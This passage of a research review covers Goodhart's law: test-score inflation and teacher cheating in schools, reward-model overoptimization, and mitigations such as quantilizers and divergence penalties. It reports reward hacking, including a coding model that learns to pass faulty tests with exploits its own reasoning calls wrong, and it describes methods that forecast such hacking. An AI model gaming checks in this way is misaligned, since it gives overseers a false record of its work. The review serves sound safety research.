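Jacob also looked at which questions pupils improved on. In maths, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on questions about basic skills and by 1.7 points on more complex ones. Scores rose by 5.7 points on computation with fractions but barely rose on multi-step word problems. The Iowa test had more plain computation than the state exam, so teachers had probably shifted time towards the topics the Iowa test covered. Pupils who learn to add fractions have learned some maths, but less than a rise in the overall score suggests.

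In reading, pupils improved about equally on every kind of question, but most at the end of the test. Correct answers rose by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the questions and by 3.6 points on the first fifth, probably because pupils concentrated for longer. Greater effort makes a score a better measure of what pupils can do, but it also makes pupils seem to have learned more than they have. Even if pupils had guessed at random on every additional question they answered, guessing would explain only 10% to 15% of the gains.

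Teachers also gave priority to the subjects whose scores had consequences. Scores in science and social studies, which had none, rose by 0.08 and 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in maths and 0.17 in reading. There is no sign that average achievement in science and social studies fell, but the lowest-achieving pupils gained less in these subjects than their classmates did.

Schools can also raise their scores by changing who takes the test. Chicago's testing policy didn't count the scores of many pupils in special education, and by 1998 it had increased the share of pupils in special education by 14–24%. Among low-scoring sixth-graders, the share rose by about 50% in the weakest schools and didn't rise in the strongest. Teachers also held more pupils back in grades where the promotion rule didn't apply, which gave these pupils another year to prepare before the test counted.

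Jacob and Levitt estimated in *Rotten Apples* that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. This did little to inflate the city's average. If cheating raised scores by half a standard deviation in 5% of classrooms, the average would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations. But the scores from those classrooms would still badly mislead the children's parents.

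### Gradual responses and cut-offs

Chicago's rules put more pressure on schools with lower past scores. Schools where more than 40% of pupils had been reaching the national average were in little danger of probation. Compared with similar pupils in those schools, sixth-graders gained an extra 0.08 standard deviations in both maths and reading at schools where 20% to 40% had been reaching it. At schools where fewer than 20% had, the extra gains were 0.16 in maths and 0.14 in reading. Scores on the stakes test rose fairly steadily with pressure, though three groups are too few to rule out a jump somewhere between them.

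The schools under the most pressure made the largest gains on the Iowa test, and their scores on the state exam, which served as the audit test, showed no significant change from the earlier trend. State exam scores in the safest schools fell below the trend. If the high-pressure schools had raised their Iowa scores mainly by giving up other learning, theirs would have been the state exam scores that fell.

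Direct stakes for pupils seem to have added to the effect. In 1998, maths scores rose by 0.14 standard deviations in the grades with a promotion rule and by 0.07 in grade 5, which had none. This difference did not appear in 1997, perhaps because some pupils in grades without the rule wrongly thought it applied to them.

Teachers can increase some responses in small steps, such as by spending ten more minutes a day on fractions or practice questions, and these responses probably grow smoothly with the stakes. But a teacher either changes pupils' answer sheets or doesn't, so cheating in one classroom can begin suddenly. Across a district, the share of cheating classrooms can still rise gradually, because teachers differ in how much pressure leads them to cheat. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating responded strongly even to fairly small changes in incentives, and they warn particularly about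 rules with a sharp cut-off.

A cut-off concentrates effort on whatever lies just below it. Suppose a Chicago school tested 400 pupils and so needed 60 to reach the national average to avoid probation. A school with 58 could avoid it by raising two more pupils to that level, but two more would not change whether a school with 20 or 120 was put on probation. Those two pupils would also have to be close to the national average already, so the rule gave schools little reason to help anyone far below it.

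Neal and Schanzenbach's *Left Behind by Design* (2010) found this pattern in Chicago after the 1996 reform, and again after the federal No Child Left Behind law introduced similar rules in 2002. Pupils in the middle of the range gained, while the lowest-achieving pupils did not. Jacob also found that pupils between the 10th and 50th percentiles generally gained more than their classmates. But these differences were much smaller than the differences between schools, so most schools probably changed their teaching for everyone instead of singling out a few pupils.

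### State tests since 2009

Each of these older studies covers a single state or district. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP across the country from 2009 to 2024, leaving out the pandemic years from 2019 to 2022 and periods when a state changed its test. Over two years, average scores rose by 0.060 standard deviations on state tests and 0.014 on NAEP.

The ratio is again about four to one, but the difference is only about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. That is roughly half what studies of the 1990s and early 2000s found, though it would still add up to a quarter of a standard deviation if it continued for a decade. Some of the difference may reflect real learning of topics that states teach and NAEP doesn't cover.

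States with larger gains on their own tests tended to have larger gains on NAEP. The correlation was 0.47 over the whole period and 0.61 since 2015, after correction for sampling error, and it would be higher if state scores contain other errors that the researchers couldn't measure directly. But in the data since 2015, a state whose gain on its own test was 0.10 standard deviations above average would be expected to have a NAEP gain only about 0.02 above average. Because state gains vary so much more than NAEP gains, taking them at face value greatly exaggerates the differences between states.

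These data don't measure how high the stakes were in each state, but they allow one rough comparison over time. At the end of 2015, Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with a law that gave states more freedom over consequences. The gap between state tests and NAEP since then, 0.049 standard deviations every two years, is no smaller than the 0.045 for the whole period. Many states had just introduced new tests, though, and researchers expect inflation to be fastest in a test's early years, which could have hidden any benefit from lower stakes.

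### Gains that lasted

Pressure from tests has also raised scores on tests without stakes. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) compared states where schools first faced consequences under the law with states where they already did. By 2007, the law had raised fourth-graders' maths scores on NAEP by about 0.23 standard deviations. Eighth-grade maths also improved, especially among low-achieving groups, but fourth-grade reading did not. Inflated scores on state tests can't explain a gain on NAEP, although the estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups of states would otherwise have followed similar trends.

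Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) used a more distant measure of success in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*. They followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into adulthood. The state rated each school partly by its pass rates, so some schools were in danger of the lowest rating while others were close to earning a higher one.

Schools in danger of the lowest rating raised their scores on the state test, and their pupils were later more likely to go to college and complete a four-year degree. They also earned more at age 25. Klein and colleagues had found large score inflation among younger pupils in the same testing program, so a program can inflate scores and still lead schools to teach better.

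Schools close to a higher rating produced no such benefit on average, and their low-scoring pupils ended up with less education and lower earnings. These schools put more low-scoring pupils into special education, where their results didn't count towards the rating. Because they were only a few passes short, they could reach the higher rating by leaving out the pupils most likely to fail, while a school that needed to raise many pupils' scores had to improve its teaching.

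## Why some proxies decline gradually and others break suddenly

The seven bodies of evidence measure optimization pressure in different units, and some of them cover only two or three levels of it.

| Case | What counts as pressure | Levels measured | Shape found | Target compared with its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, judged by a model | KL divergence, candidates or training steps | Many, closely spaced | Smooth peak and decline | Mostly above; below in some very long runs |
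| Learned reward, judged by people | The same | A few | Peak and decline in the one wide sweep | Above after light tuning |
| Simulated environments | Network size, penalty weight or closeness to the optimum | A few for designed proxies, 27 for random ones | Some sudden breaks with designed proxies; usually no decline with random ones | Far below after the breaks |
| Automatic checks | Training steps | Many in some experiments | Gradual decline with rubrics; steep rise of coding exploits | Often above overall, below where the check is exploitable |
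| Reused benchmarks | Repeated testing over years | Dozens of models, thousands of submissions | Continued gain | Well above |
| Recommender systems | Weight on engagement, or ads per hour | Two or three rankings; nine ad levels | Unknown for engagement; discounted gain for ads | Slightly above for engagement, but below for politics |
| School tests | Stakes | Two or three | Discounted gain, sometimes none | Slightly above or unchanged |

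The clearest sudden breaks come from reinforcement learning, where an agent can learn to do something new. Proxies decline more gradually where people mostly choose among existing options, as with benchmarks. The table alone can't show whether this difference explains the shapes of the curves, because nobody knows how much optimization pressure, measured in nats, a school district applies. Theory can help because different causes of failure should produce different curves.

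### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy as the target plus an error independent of the target. They keep only the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then ask what happens to the average target value as the threshold rises without limit.

If the error is light-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare faster than under any exponential distribution, the average target keeps rising, without limit unless the target itself has a maximum. If the error is heavy-tailed and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average target eventually falls back to its value before selection. The paper calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the average target doesn't end up below that value.

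Whether a proxy declines gradually or breaks suddenly depends on the most likely way to reach a high score. If target and error are both standard normal, a total of 6 can come from 3 and 3 or from 0 and 6. The first combination is about 8,000 times as likely, so the top scorers usually have a good deal of both. If the error is heavy-tailed, a high score is more likely to come from a single enormous error, and an option with such an error can score highly without being any good.

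In a small example, half the restaurants in a city are good (target 1), half are bad (target 0), and each restaurant's rating is its target value plus an error. The table shows the share of good restaurants among the highest rated for three kinds of error. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has an average of 1, and the power-law error exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³.

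| Restaurants kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Top 10% | 87% | 73% | 78% |
| Top 1% | 95% | 73% | 65% |
| Top 0.1% | 97% | 73% | 57% |
| Top millionth | 99.5% | 73% | 51% |

Before any selection, the power-law rating has the highest correlation with quality, at 0.50 compared with 0.45 for the other two ratings. The share of good restaurants peaks at 89%, when the visitor keeps the top 56%, and every stricter cut lowers it. But the decline is spread over several orders of magnitude in the strictness of the cut, and the visitor never does worse than by choosing at random.

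Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens were roughly normally distributed. So were the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but it was unclear whether its scores for random strings were heavy-tailed. The researchers then searched for strings that the larger model scored unusually highly. A language model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.03 points of average reward, while its KL divergence from the original model would be 13 nats.

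This is moderately good evidence of light tails. It concerns the scores rather than the errors, although a light-tailed score usually implies a light-tailed error. A sample of 16,000 also covers only about the first 9 nats of best-of-n selection, and no search can cover every possible string.

Heavy tails may be more common once a system changes its surroundings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever a recommender shows. The proxy was a forecast of the user's satisfaction that was right about the original taste but underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, proxy and target had a correlation of 0.8. But the version with the highest proxy score had a target score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. The researchers present this toy model as suggestive only.

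### When the error depends on the target

If reward models have light-tailed, independent errors, tuning against them should never lower the target, but Gao and colleagues measured a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, because answers that the proxy overrates tend to have features the judge dislikes. OpenAI's reward models could also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

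Whether the error is independent of the target matters a great deal, as one of the paper's examples shows. If the target is standard normal and the error is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2, stricter selection raises the average target without limit. If the error is then removed for every option whose target is above 1 or below −1, the proxy becomes more accurate, but the average target under extreme selection approaches only 1. This is because the best options no longer benefit from positive errors, so mediocre options with large errors outscore them. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the selected options concentrate near the upper edge of the range that still has errors.)

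Majka and El-Mhamdi define four regimes that don't require independence.

| Regime | Correlation among the top scorers | Average target as selection becomes extreme |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Approaches its minimum |

When target and error are both normal and the target varies more, the regime is benign whether or not the two are related. That relationship matters more when the error is heavy-tailed. In the paper's example, the target averages 1 and can't go below 0, and worse options tend to have larger errors. The highest scores then go to the worst options, so the average target among the top scorers falls towards 0. If the error were independent of the target but had an equally heavy tail, that average would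 only return to 1.

The definitions of "strong" and "weak" vary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a regime strong when the correlation among the top scorers turns negative, as it does with the power-law restaurant ratings. Those ratings are weak under the later definition, because the share of good restaurants returns to 50% instead of falling to zero.

Maier and colleagues argue from these results that the harmful regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human preferences have many dimensions that a proxy doesn't constrain, and the error can grow along any of them. They also argue that nobody can predict the breaking point, because that would require knowing how the error is distributed, and nobody can write down the true goal.

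The second argument is stronger than the first. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the position of the peak, even with a gold reward available. But the theorems cover only a few families of distributions and can't show which regime is typical. Among the seven cases, reused benchmarks were clearly benign. Researchers can also sometimes find a peak by raising the optimization pressure in steps and measuring the target at each one, if the damage is reversible.

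### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy that omits part of the target is a common source of dependent errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a world with several valuable attributes that compete for limited resources. The target rises with every attribute, but the proxy includes only some of them.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true goal is the sum of all four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers can measure the first two, so they use those as the proxy. The table shows the system over time, starting with high diversity and well-being (the numbers are invented to fit the constraint).

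| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, optimization slightly reduces diversity and well-being but greatly increases revenue and engagement quality, which benefits everyone. After the target peaks, the losses outweigh the gains. Raising the proxy from 10 to 14 lowers the target by 4 points, and the last 0.14 lowers it by almost 2 more. Unlike an independent heavy-tailed error, this process can leave the target well below its starting value.

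Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes the target below any given level. One condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns combined with costs that don't fall are typically enough for this. Another condition is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

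Another of their theorems explains why such a proxy can work well at first. If the proxy includes the attributes that matter most in the current situation, and the optimizer sacrifices the others only when that helps the proxy, small improvements in the proxy also improve the target. Together, the two theorems predict that the target will rise and eventually fall, but not how far apart the rise and fall will be.

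The model leaves out cases in which one improvement makes another easier, as when children who learn to read better can also learn more science. When Chicago attached stakes to maths and reading, average scores in science and social studies showed no sign of falling. Optimizing a proxy that omits something important can therefore take a long time to do harm.

### New behaviour and opposition

When an optimizer trades one attribute for another, performance on the true goal usually changes continuously. A sudden change is more likely when the optimizer switches to another kind of behaviour, as when the simulated car stopped merging and parked on the ramp.

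*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* describes such a switch in a 14-billion-parameter coding model. The tests used in training had three loopholes, one of which allowed an object programmed to count as equal to anything to pass. The model's pass rate on these tests climbed to 86%, while its pass rate on a complete set of tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

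The model's assessment of its exploits also changed. When the researchers showed it a fixed set of exploits, its reasoning treated 82% of them as correct solutions at step 40 and 14% at step 200. At step 200, the reasoning described the output as wrong in 74% of cases.

The researchers then copied the model at about step 180 and continued training the copies with different rewards. When they closed two loopholes, 85% to 91% of the remaining hacks used the third. When they switched to the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% of answers to 3%. But when they restored the faulty tests after 80 steps of this, hacking passed 25% again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

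The effect of a given amount of optimization pressure therefore depended on what the model had already learned, so a single curve plotting the true goal against pressure can't represent it. For the same reason, a period of good behaviour under a better proxy doesn't return such a model to its original state.

People can also switch to new behaviour in response to a measure, but they switch at different points, as the cheating teachers in Chicago did, so the total effect is gradual. When an AI model used by millions of people changes its behaviour, every copy changes at once, so there is no variation to smooth out the effect.

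### Do the four mechanisms appear in order?

*Embedded Agency* proposes that, roughly, the four mechanisms of Goodhart's law start to appear in order as optimization increases, beginning with regressional failure, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial failure. If so, a developer who has dealt with one kind of failure should expect another with further optimization.

The evidence supports putting loss from lucky errors first in this order. Even light selection on any noisy proxy causes some of this loss, and with benchmarks it is often the main kind. Extremal failure tends to come later. In the experiments with learned rewards, the target rose for several nats of optimization before it declined.

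Where causal failure falls in the sequence is harder to test. Best-of-n sampling can reach extremal failure without causal failure. Reinforcement learning in a simulator can produce both, but none of the experiments separates them.

Adversarial failure often happens much earlier than in the proposed order. Teachers in Chicago cheated under stakes that raised scores only moderately, and companies tested many private models on Chatbot Arena before publishing one. In the restaurant example, a visitor who compares three ratings applies very little pressure, but the owners may have been manipulating those ratings for years.

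The order is more plausible for a single optimizer working alone. *Embedded Agency* partly addresses such cases when it explains that a system's own optimization produces adversaries only once that optimization is powerful. The grader's growing influence on later versions of o3 fits this, though learning to please a grader does not amount to working against it. When other people have a stake in the measure, their incentives matter more than how hard its user optimizes.

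### When suddenness comes from the measurement

The same decline can look gradual or sudden depending on what the horizontal axis measures. In the recommender example, the target falls gradually as resources move from one pair of attributes to the other. When the target is plotted against the proxy score instead, it drops steeply at the end, because the proxy has almost stopped rising while the target keeps falling.

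The choice of horizontal axis can change which proxy appears worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi report that in their heavy-tailed example, the target falls faster with a lighter tail when plotted against the proxy threshold. But a lighter tail also means that fewer options pass any given threshold. When the target is plotted against the fraction of options kept, the difference disappears under strict selection, because the average target is approximately equal to that fraction whatever the weight of the tail. For example, keeping the top millionth of options leaves an average target of about one millionth.

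Stretching the axis can flatten a steep slope, but it can't remove a real jump like the simulated car's switch from merging to parking.

Averaging across runs can hide sudden breaks, as it would for the traffic runs that either collapsed or stayed healthy. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's answers are hacks, and reports that onset varies substantially between runs with identical settings. The average hacking rate across such runs could rise gradually even if the rate jumped suddenly in every run.

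The smooth curves for learned rewards are averages, so they also hide jumps on single questions, such as the sponge riddle. A smooth average is still reassuring for someone who cares about typical quality, but less so if one very bad answer can do lasting damage.

### Whether mild optimization gives a warning

A proxy's good results under mild selection are weak evidence of how it will perform under strong selection. In the restaurant example, the power-law rating beats the exponential one at the top 10% but loses to it at the top 1%, so a trial limited to mild selection would have favoured the proxy that later fails.

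El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more extreme case, in which target and error both follow power laws and the error has the heavier tail. The error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the target's, so the initial correlation is above 0.9999. The harmful effect appears only when selection keeps about one option in 4 million, which is roughly 15 nats of pressure, well beyond the 10 nats Gao and colleagues reached.

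Declines caused by trade-offs between attributes are easier to see coming. In the recommender example, each extra point of proxy adds less to the target well before the target peaks. These shrinking gains are visible only to someone who measures the target, and they don't always mean a decline is coming, because the gains from a sound proxy shrink too.

A switch to new behaviour can be detectable in the model beforehand, even though the target may show no sign of it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* describes a test in which the model must say, for each of a fixed set of exploits, whether it solves the task, whether the faulty check would accept it, and why. The score is the share of exploits for which the model gives clear answers to all three questions. On average, the score passed 0.35 at about step 124, some 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

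The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current rate of hacking showed. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, the rate 20 steps later was about 5% for those with a low score and 37% for those with a high score. Where 15% to 30% of answers were already hacks but the score was low, the later rate was only 25%. Signals inside the network appeared a few steps earlier still.

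After seeing the data, the researchers chose the 0.35 threshold to describe it, though they report the same order of events at nearby thresholds. More importantly, they already knew the loopholes and could write test questions about them. A developer who doesn't know what an exploit would look like can't write those questions.

*SimHack* instead predicts before training begins when hacking will start. It uses ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to estimate how hacking spreads, then simulates training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. Across eight held-out training set-ups, its error in predicting the median onset was 11%. Estimates based on five real runs of the larger model were off by 24%, because onset varies widely from run to run.

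The initial rate of hacking by itself was a poor predictor of onset. Some models that rarely hacked at first reached onset sooner than models that hacked more. At the start in one environment, programs that were merely wrong often passed the visible tests, while programs with hardcoded expected outputs were much rarer but eventually dominated.

Such forecasts require smaller runs in which a detector has already recognized the same kind of hacking. They can help a developer estimate when a known failure will appear in a larger model, but they can't predict a failure that the smaller model is unable to produce.

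## What the evidence implies for limiting optimization

In most of the seven cases, moderate optimization left the target above its starting level. This supports *mild optimization*, meaning any strategy that deliberately stops short of maximizing the proxy. These strategies limit different things, and some limits that keep average results good still allow rare disasters to become thousands of times more common.

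### Quantilizers and rare disasters

Jessica Taylor proposed the best-known design, the *quantilizer*, in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. A quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, the restaurant visitor would pick at random from the top-rated tenth of restaurants.

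Discarding the other 90% makes each remaining option ten times as likely as before. A quantilizer can't make any event more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. Designers don't need to know which options are harmful, as long as the base distribution rarely includes them. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy score, because the guarantee sets a maximum probability for each option and a quantilizer gives the top options their maximum.

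Best-of-n sampling has the same guarantee, with n in place of 1/q. The winner can be a disaster only if at least one of the n candidates is, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance that a single draw is. Best-of-16 can therefore raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 16 in a million. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 has the same cap, but if proxy scores are normally distributed, its choices average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16.

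A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, but another process with the same divergence could raise the probability of a single event from one in a million to about 16.5%. KL divergence averages the logarithm of each change in probability, so making the event 165,000 times as likely counts as only 12 nats, weighted by the event's new probability of 16.5%.

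The *chi-squared divergence* is stricter. It averages the increase itself instead of its logarithm, then subtracts 1, which gives 7.26 for best-of-16. The table shows the highest probability each limit allows when that limit is set to match best-of-16.

| Limit | Base probability of one in a million | Base probability of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| At most 16 times as likely | 16 in a million | 0.016 in a million |
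| Chi-squared divergence of 7.26 | 2,700 in a million | 85 in a million |
| KL divergence of 1.84 nats | 165,000 in a million | 105,000 in a million |

An optimizer would approach these worst cases only if the disastrous outcome scored very well on the proxy. Coding exploits do score well, and training can raise an exploit from 0.1% of answers to most of them, while best-of-16 sampling could raise it from 0.1% to at most 1.6%.

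Good average results don't rule out such disasters. If 1,000 test outputs include no disaster, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, which is 3,000 times a base rate of one in a million.

The cap also applies only to a single choice. An agent that picks from the top half of its options at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence of actions about a million times as likely. If the harm from each step adds up, the expected total at most doubles. But if the harm comes from a particular combination of steps, that harm can become about a million times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent can avoid this problem by quantilizing over whole plans, but comparing whole plans in advance is much harder.

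### Three tests of quantilizers

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want.

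The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. They did better on the true goal than agents trained to maximize the proxy in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01 (the top 1% of demonstrations). A lack of data may partly explain this, since the top 1% contained about 38 demonstrations for the robot, nine for the car and four for pinball.

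Carey also proved that a quantilizer is the best choice in the worst case only if there is a limit to how far the proxy can underestimate an option. Without such a limit, the options the quantilizer discards could be the ones that made the base distribution good. If the limit is instead on how far the proxy can overestimate an option, either full optimization or plain imitation has a better guarantee than any quantilizer.

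### Choosing a limit from the proxy's reliability

The 1/q guarantee leaves the choice of q open. *Another view of quantilizers* derives q from the proxy's average error under the base distribution. If that average is at most k, the average error among a quantilizer's choices is at most k/q, because a quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The average target value of its choices is therefore at least the average proxy score of the top fraction q, minus k/q. If only the average error is known about the target, some quantilizer has the best worst-case result of any strategy, unless doing nothing is better.

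The table gives the best q when proxy scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Average error, k | Best q | Guaranteed average target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 1.94 |
| 0.05 | 10.5% | 1.26 |
| 0.20 | 31% | 0.49 |

A developer could estimate k by comparing the proxy with the target on held-out outputs from the base distribution. A more reliable proxy would then justify more optimization. If the developer also knows how uncertain each option's proxy score is, the best strategy may be to skip some of the highest-scoring options because their scores are too uncertain.

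This approach is vulnerable to rare, enormous errors, which can dominate the average. An error of 1,000 standard deviations in one of every 10,000 outputs adds 0.1 to k, but a test of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of missing it.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule for reinforcement learning that instead requires knowing an upper limit on the angle between the proxy's direction and the target's. Training stops when the proxy's rate of increase, per unit of distance the policy moves, falls below its steepest possible rate multiplied by the sine of that limit.

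For the cleaning robot with the proxy 2x + y, the steepest rate is √5, or about 2.24. If its owner believes the angle is at most 53°, which has a sine of 0.8, the robot should stop when the rate falls below 1.79. The rate drops to 1 at the edge of the square, so the robot stops there, with the target at 1.25, its highest value on the path. If the owner wrongly believes the angle is at most 20°, the threshold is only 0.76. The robot then continues to the corner, and the target falls to 1, just as it would without a rule.

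With the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every decline in the researchers' random decision problems, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Most of these problems had no decline to prevent, and most of the declines that did occur were small. The rule has to protect against every target within the given angle, so it often stops while the actual target is still rising. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

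### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy and the target have a positive correlation r under the base policy. They proved that

target gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy and both gains are in standard deviations. The proxy gain counts in the policy's favour, and the term under the square root is a deduction for how far the policy has moved. A higher correlation makes the deduction smaller.

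Applying the formula to the normal example, where r is 0.71, shows how cautious it is.

| Candidates | Proxy gain | Guaranteed target gain | Actual target gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 1.77 | −0.20 | 1.25 |

The guaranteed gain peaks at about four candidates, but the actual gain keeps rising. Someone who knew only the correlation couldn't tell this harmless case from one where the target collapses.

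The formula is a reason to penalize the chi-squared divergence during training. The usual penalty limits changes in the policy's actions, while this one also limits changes in the situations the policy reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with other penalties in the three simulators from Pan and colleagues, a chatbot trained on a learned reward, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward.

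| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

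For a chatbot that gives single replies, the two ways of applying a penalty are equivalent, so penalties differ only in the choice of divergence. In the glucose simulator, most of the improvement came from penalizing changes in which situations arise. A KL penalty applied that way scored −48.9, almost as well as the chi-squared penalty.

In the traffic and glucose simulators, agents trained with the chi-squared penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward produced. In the epidemic simulator they achieved only 11%, because staying near the base policy ruled out most of the possible improvement.

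The table reports each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers found by computing the true reward. Developers usually can't compute the true reward. The chi-squared penalty tended to work over a wider range of strengths, so a developer who had to guess the strength would probably do better with it.

### More candidates without more pressure

With best-of-n, drawing more candidates also increases optimization pressure. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can perform well if n is chosen correctly but gets worse beyond a critical number of candidates. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of candidates from the optimization pressure by applying a chi-squared penalty while choosing among a model's answers, without further training.

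Under such a penalty, the ideal strategy ignores answers below a threshold score and multiplies the probability of each remaining answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold. The strength of the penalty determines this distribution, and drawing more candidates only makes the method approximate it more accurately, so performance doesn't fall as n grows. Because proxy scores in this framework have a maximum, the ideal distribution also limits how much more likely any answer can become, as a quantilizer does.

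On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method's accuracy did not decline. The developer still has to choose the strength of the penalty.

Huang and colleagues also proved that every method of choosing answers with an imperfect proxy will, in some cases, fall short of a better strategy by at least √C × ε/4. Here ε is the proxy's typical error on the base model's answers (the square root of its mean squared error), and C measures how much more likely the better strategy is than the base model to give the answers it gives. With an error of 0.1 and a C of 100, the shortfall is at least 0.25. If those answers were 100 times rarer under the base model, the proxy's error would have to be ten times smaller to keep this minimum the same.

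### Better proxies instead of weaker optimization

Developers can reduce a proxy's error by training several reward models (an *ensemble*) and combining their scores. In the normal example, averaging five proxies with independent errors raises the share of the proxy gain that is real from 50% to 83%. Best-of-16 then improves the target by 1.61 standard deviations instead of 1.25. A single proxy would need more than 50 candidates to match this, which would also raise the upper limit on the rate of rare disasters from 16 times the base rate to more than 50 times.

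The benefit is smaller when the proxies share errors. If half of each proxy's error variance is common to all five, the gain is 1.40, and even an unlimited number of proxies would raise it only to 1.44. Reward models trained on the same people's judgements are probably closer to this case.

An ensemble of reward models can also show where the proxy is uncertain. Coste and colleagues tried using the lowest score in the ensemble or subtracting a penalty when its members disagreed. Both methods nearly eliminated overoptimization with best-of-n sampling and reduced it in reinforcement learning. Adding a small KL penalty during reinforcement learning then prevented overoptimization without lowering performance, while a single reward model needed a larger KL penalty that did lower performance.

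Wang and colleagues argue that developers need both better proxies and limits on optimization. Limiting optimization doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and even a better reward can still fail if it is optimized too hard. In the reading experiment where the reward model wasn't given the story, no stopping point could have made the proxy a good guide to the right answer.

### A theorem that some pressure beats none

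The theorem called "Goldilocks' law" in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives mild optimization some support in principle. It concerns an agent that starts with the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true goal. The agent then maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting policies),

where λ is the optimization pressure. However little the proxy may reveal about the true goal, some proxy and some λ above zero give a better average result than no optimization, as long as the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they really are.

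When λ is close to zero, a small increase in λ makes policies with higher proxy rewards slightly more likely, so the true reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy across the starting policies. Any proxy with a positive covariance therefore helps at first. But this covariance doesn't determine how long the improvement lasts, and the theorem provides no method for finding a suitable proxy or λ.

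The claim that maximum optimization does worse than none depends on a separate theorem with stronger assumptions. In its basic form, the theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is tells you nothing about how good any other is. It gives the minimum information a proxy must contain for a fully capable agent to stay above a safety threshold. This minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as it becomes less likely that the agent can bring about any particular outcome.

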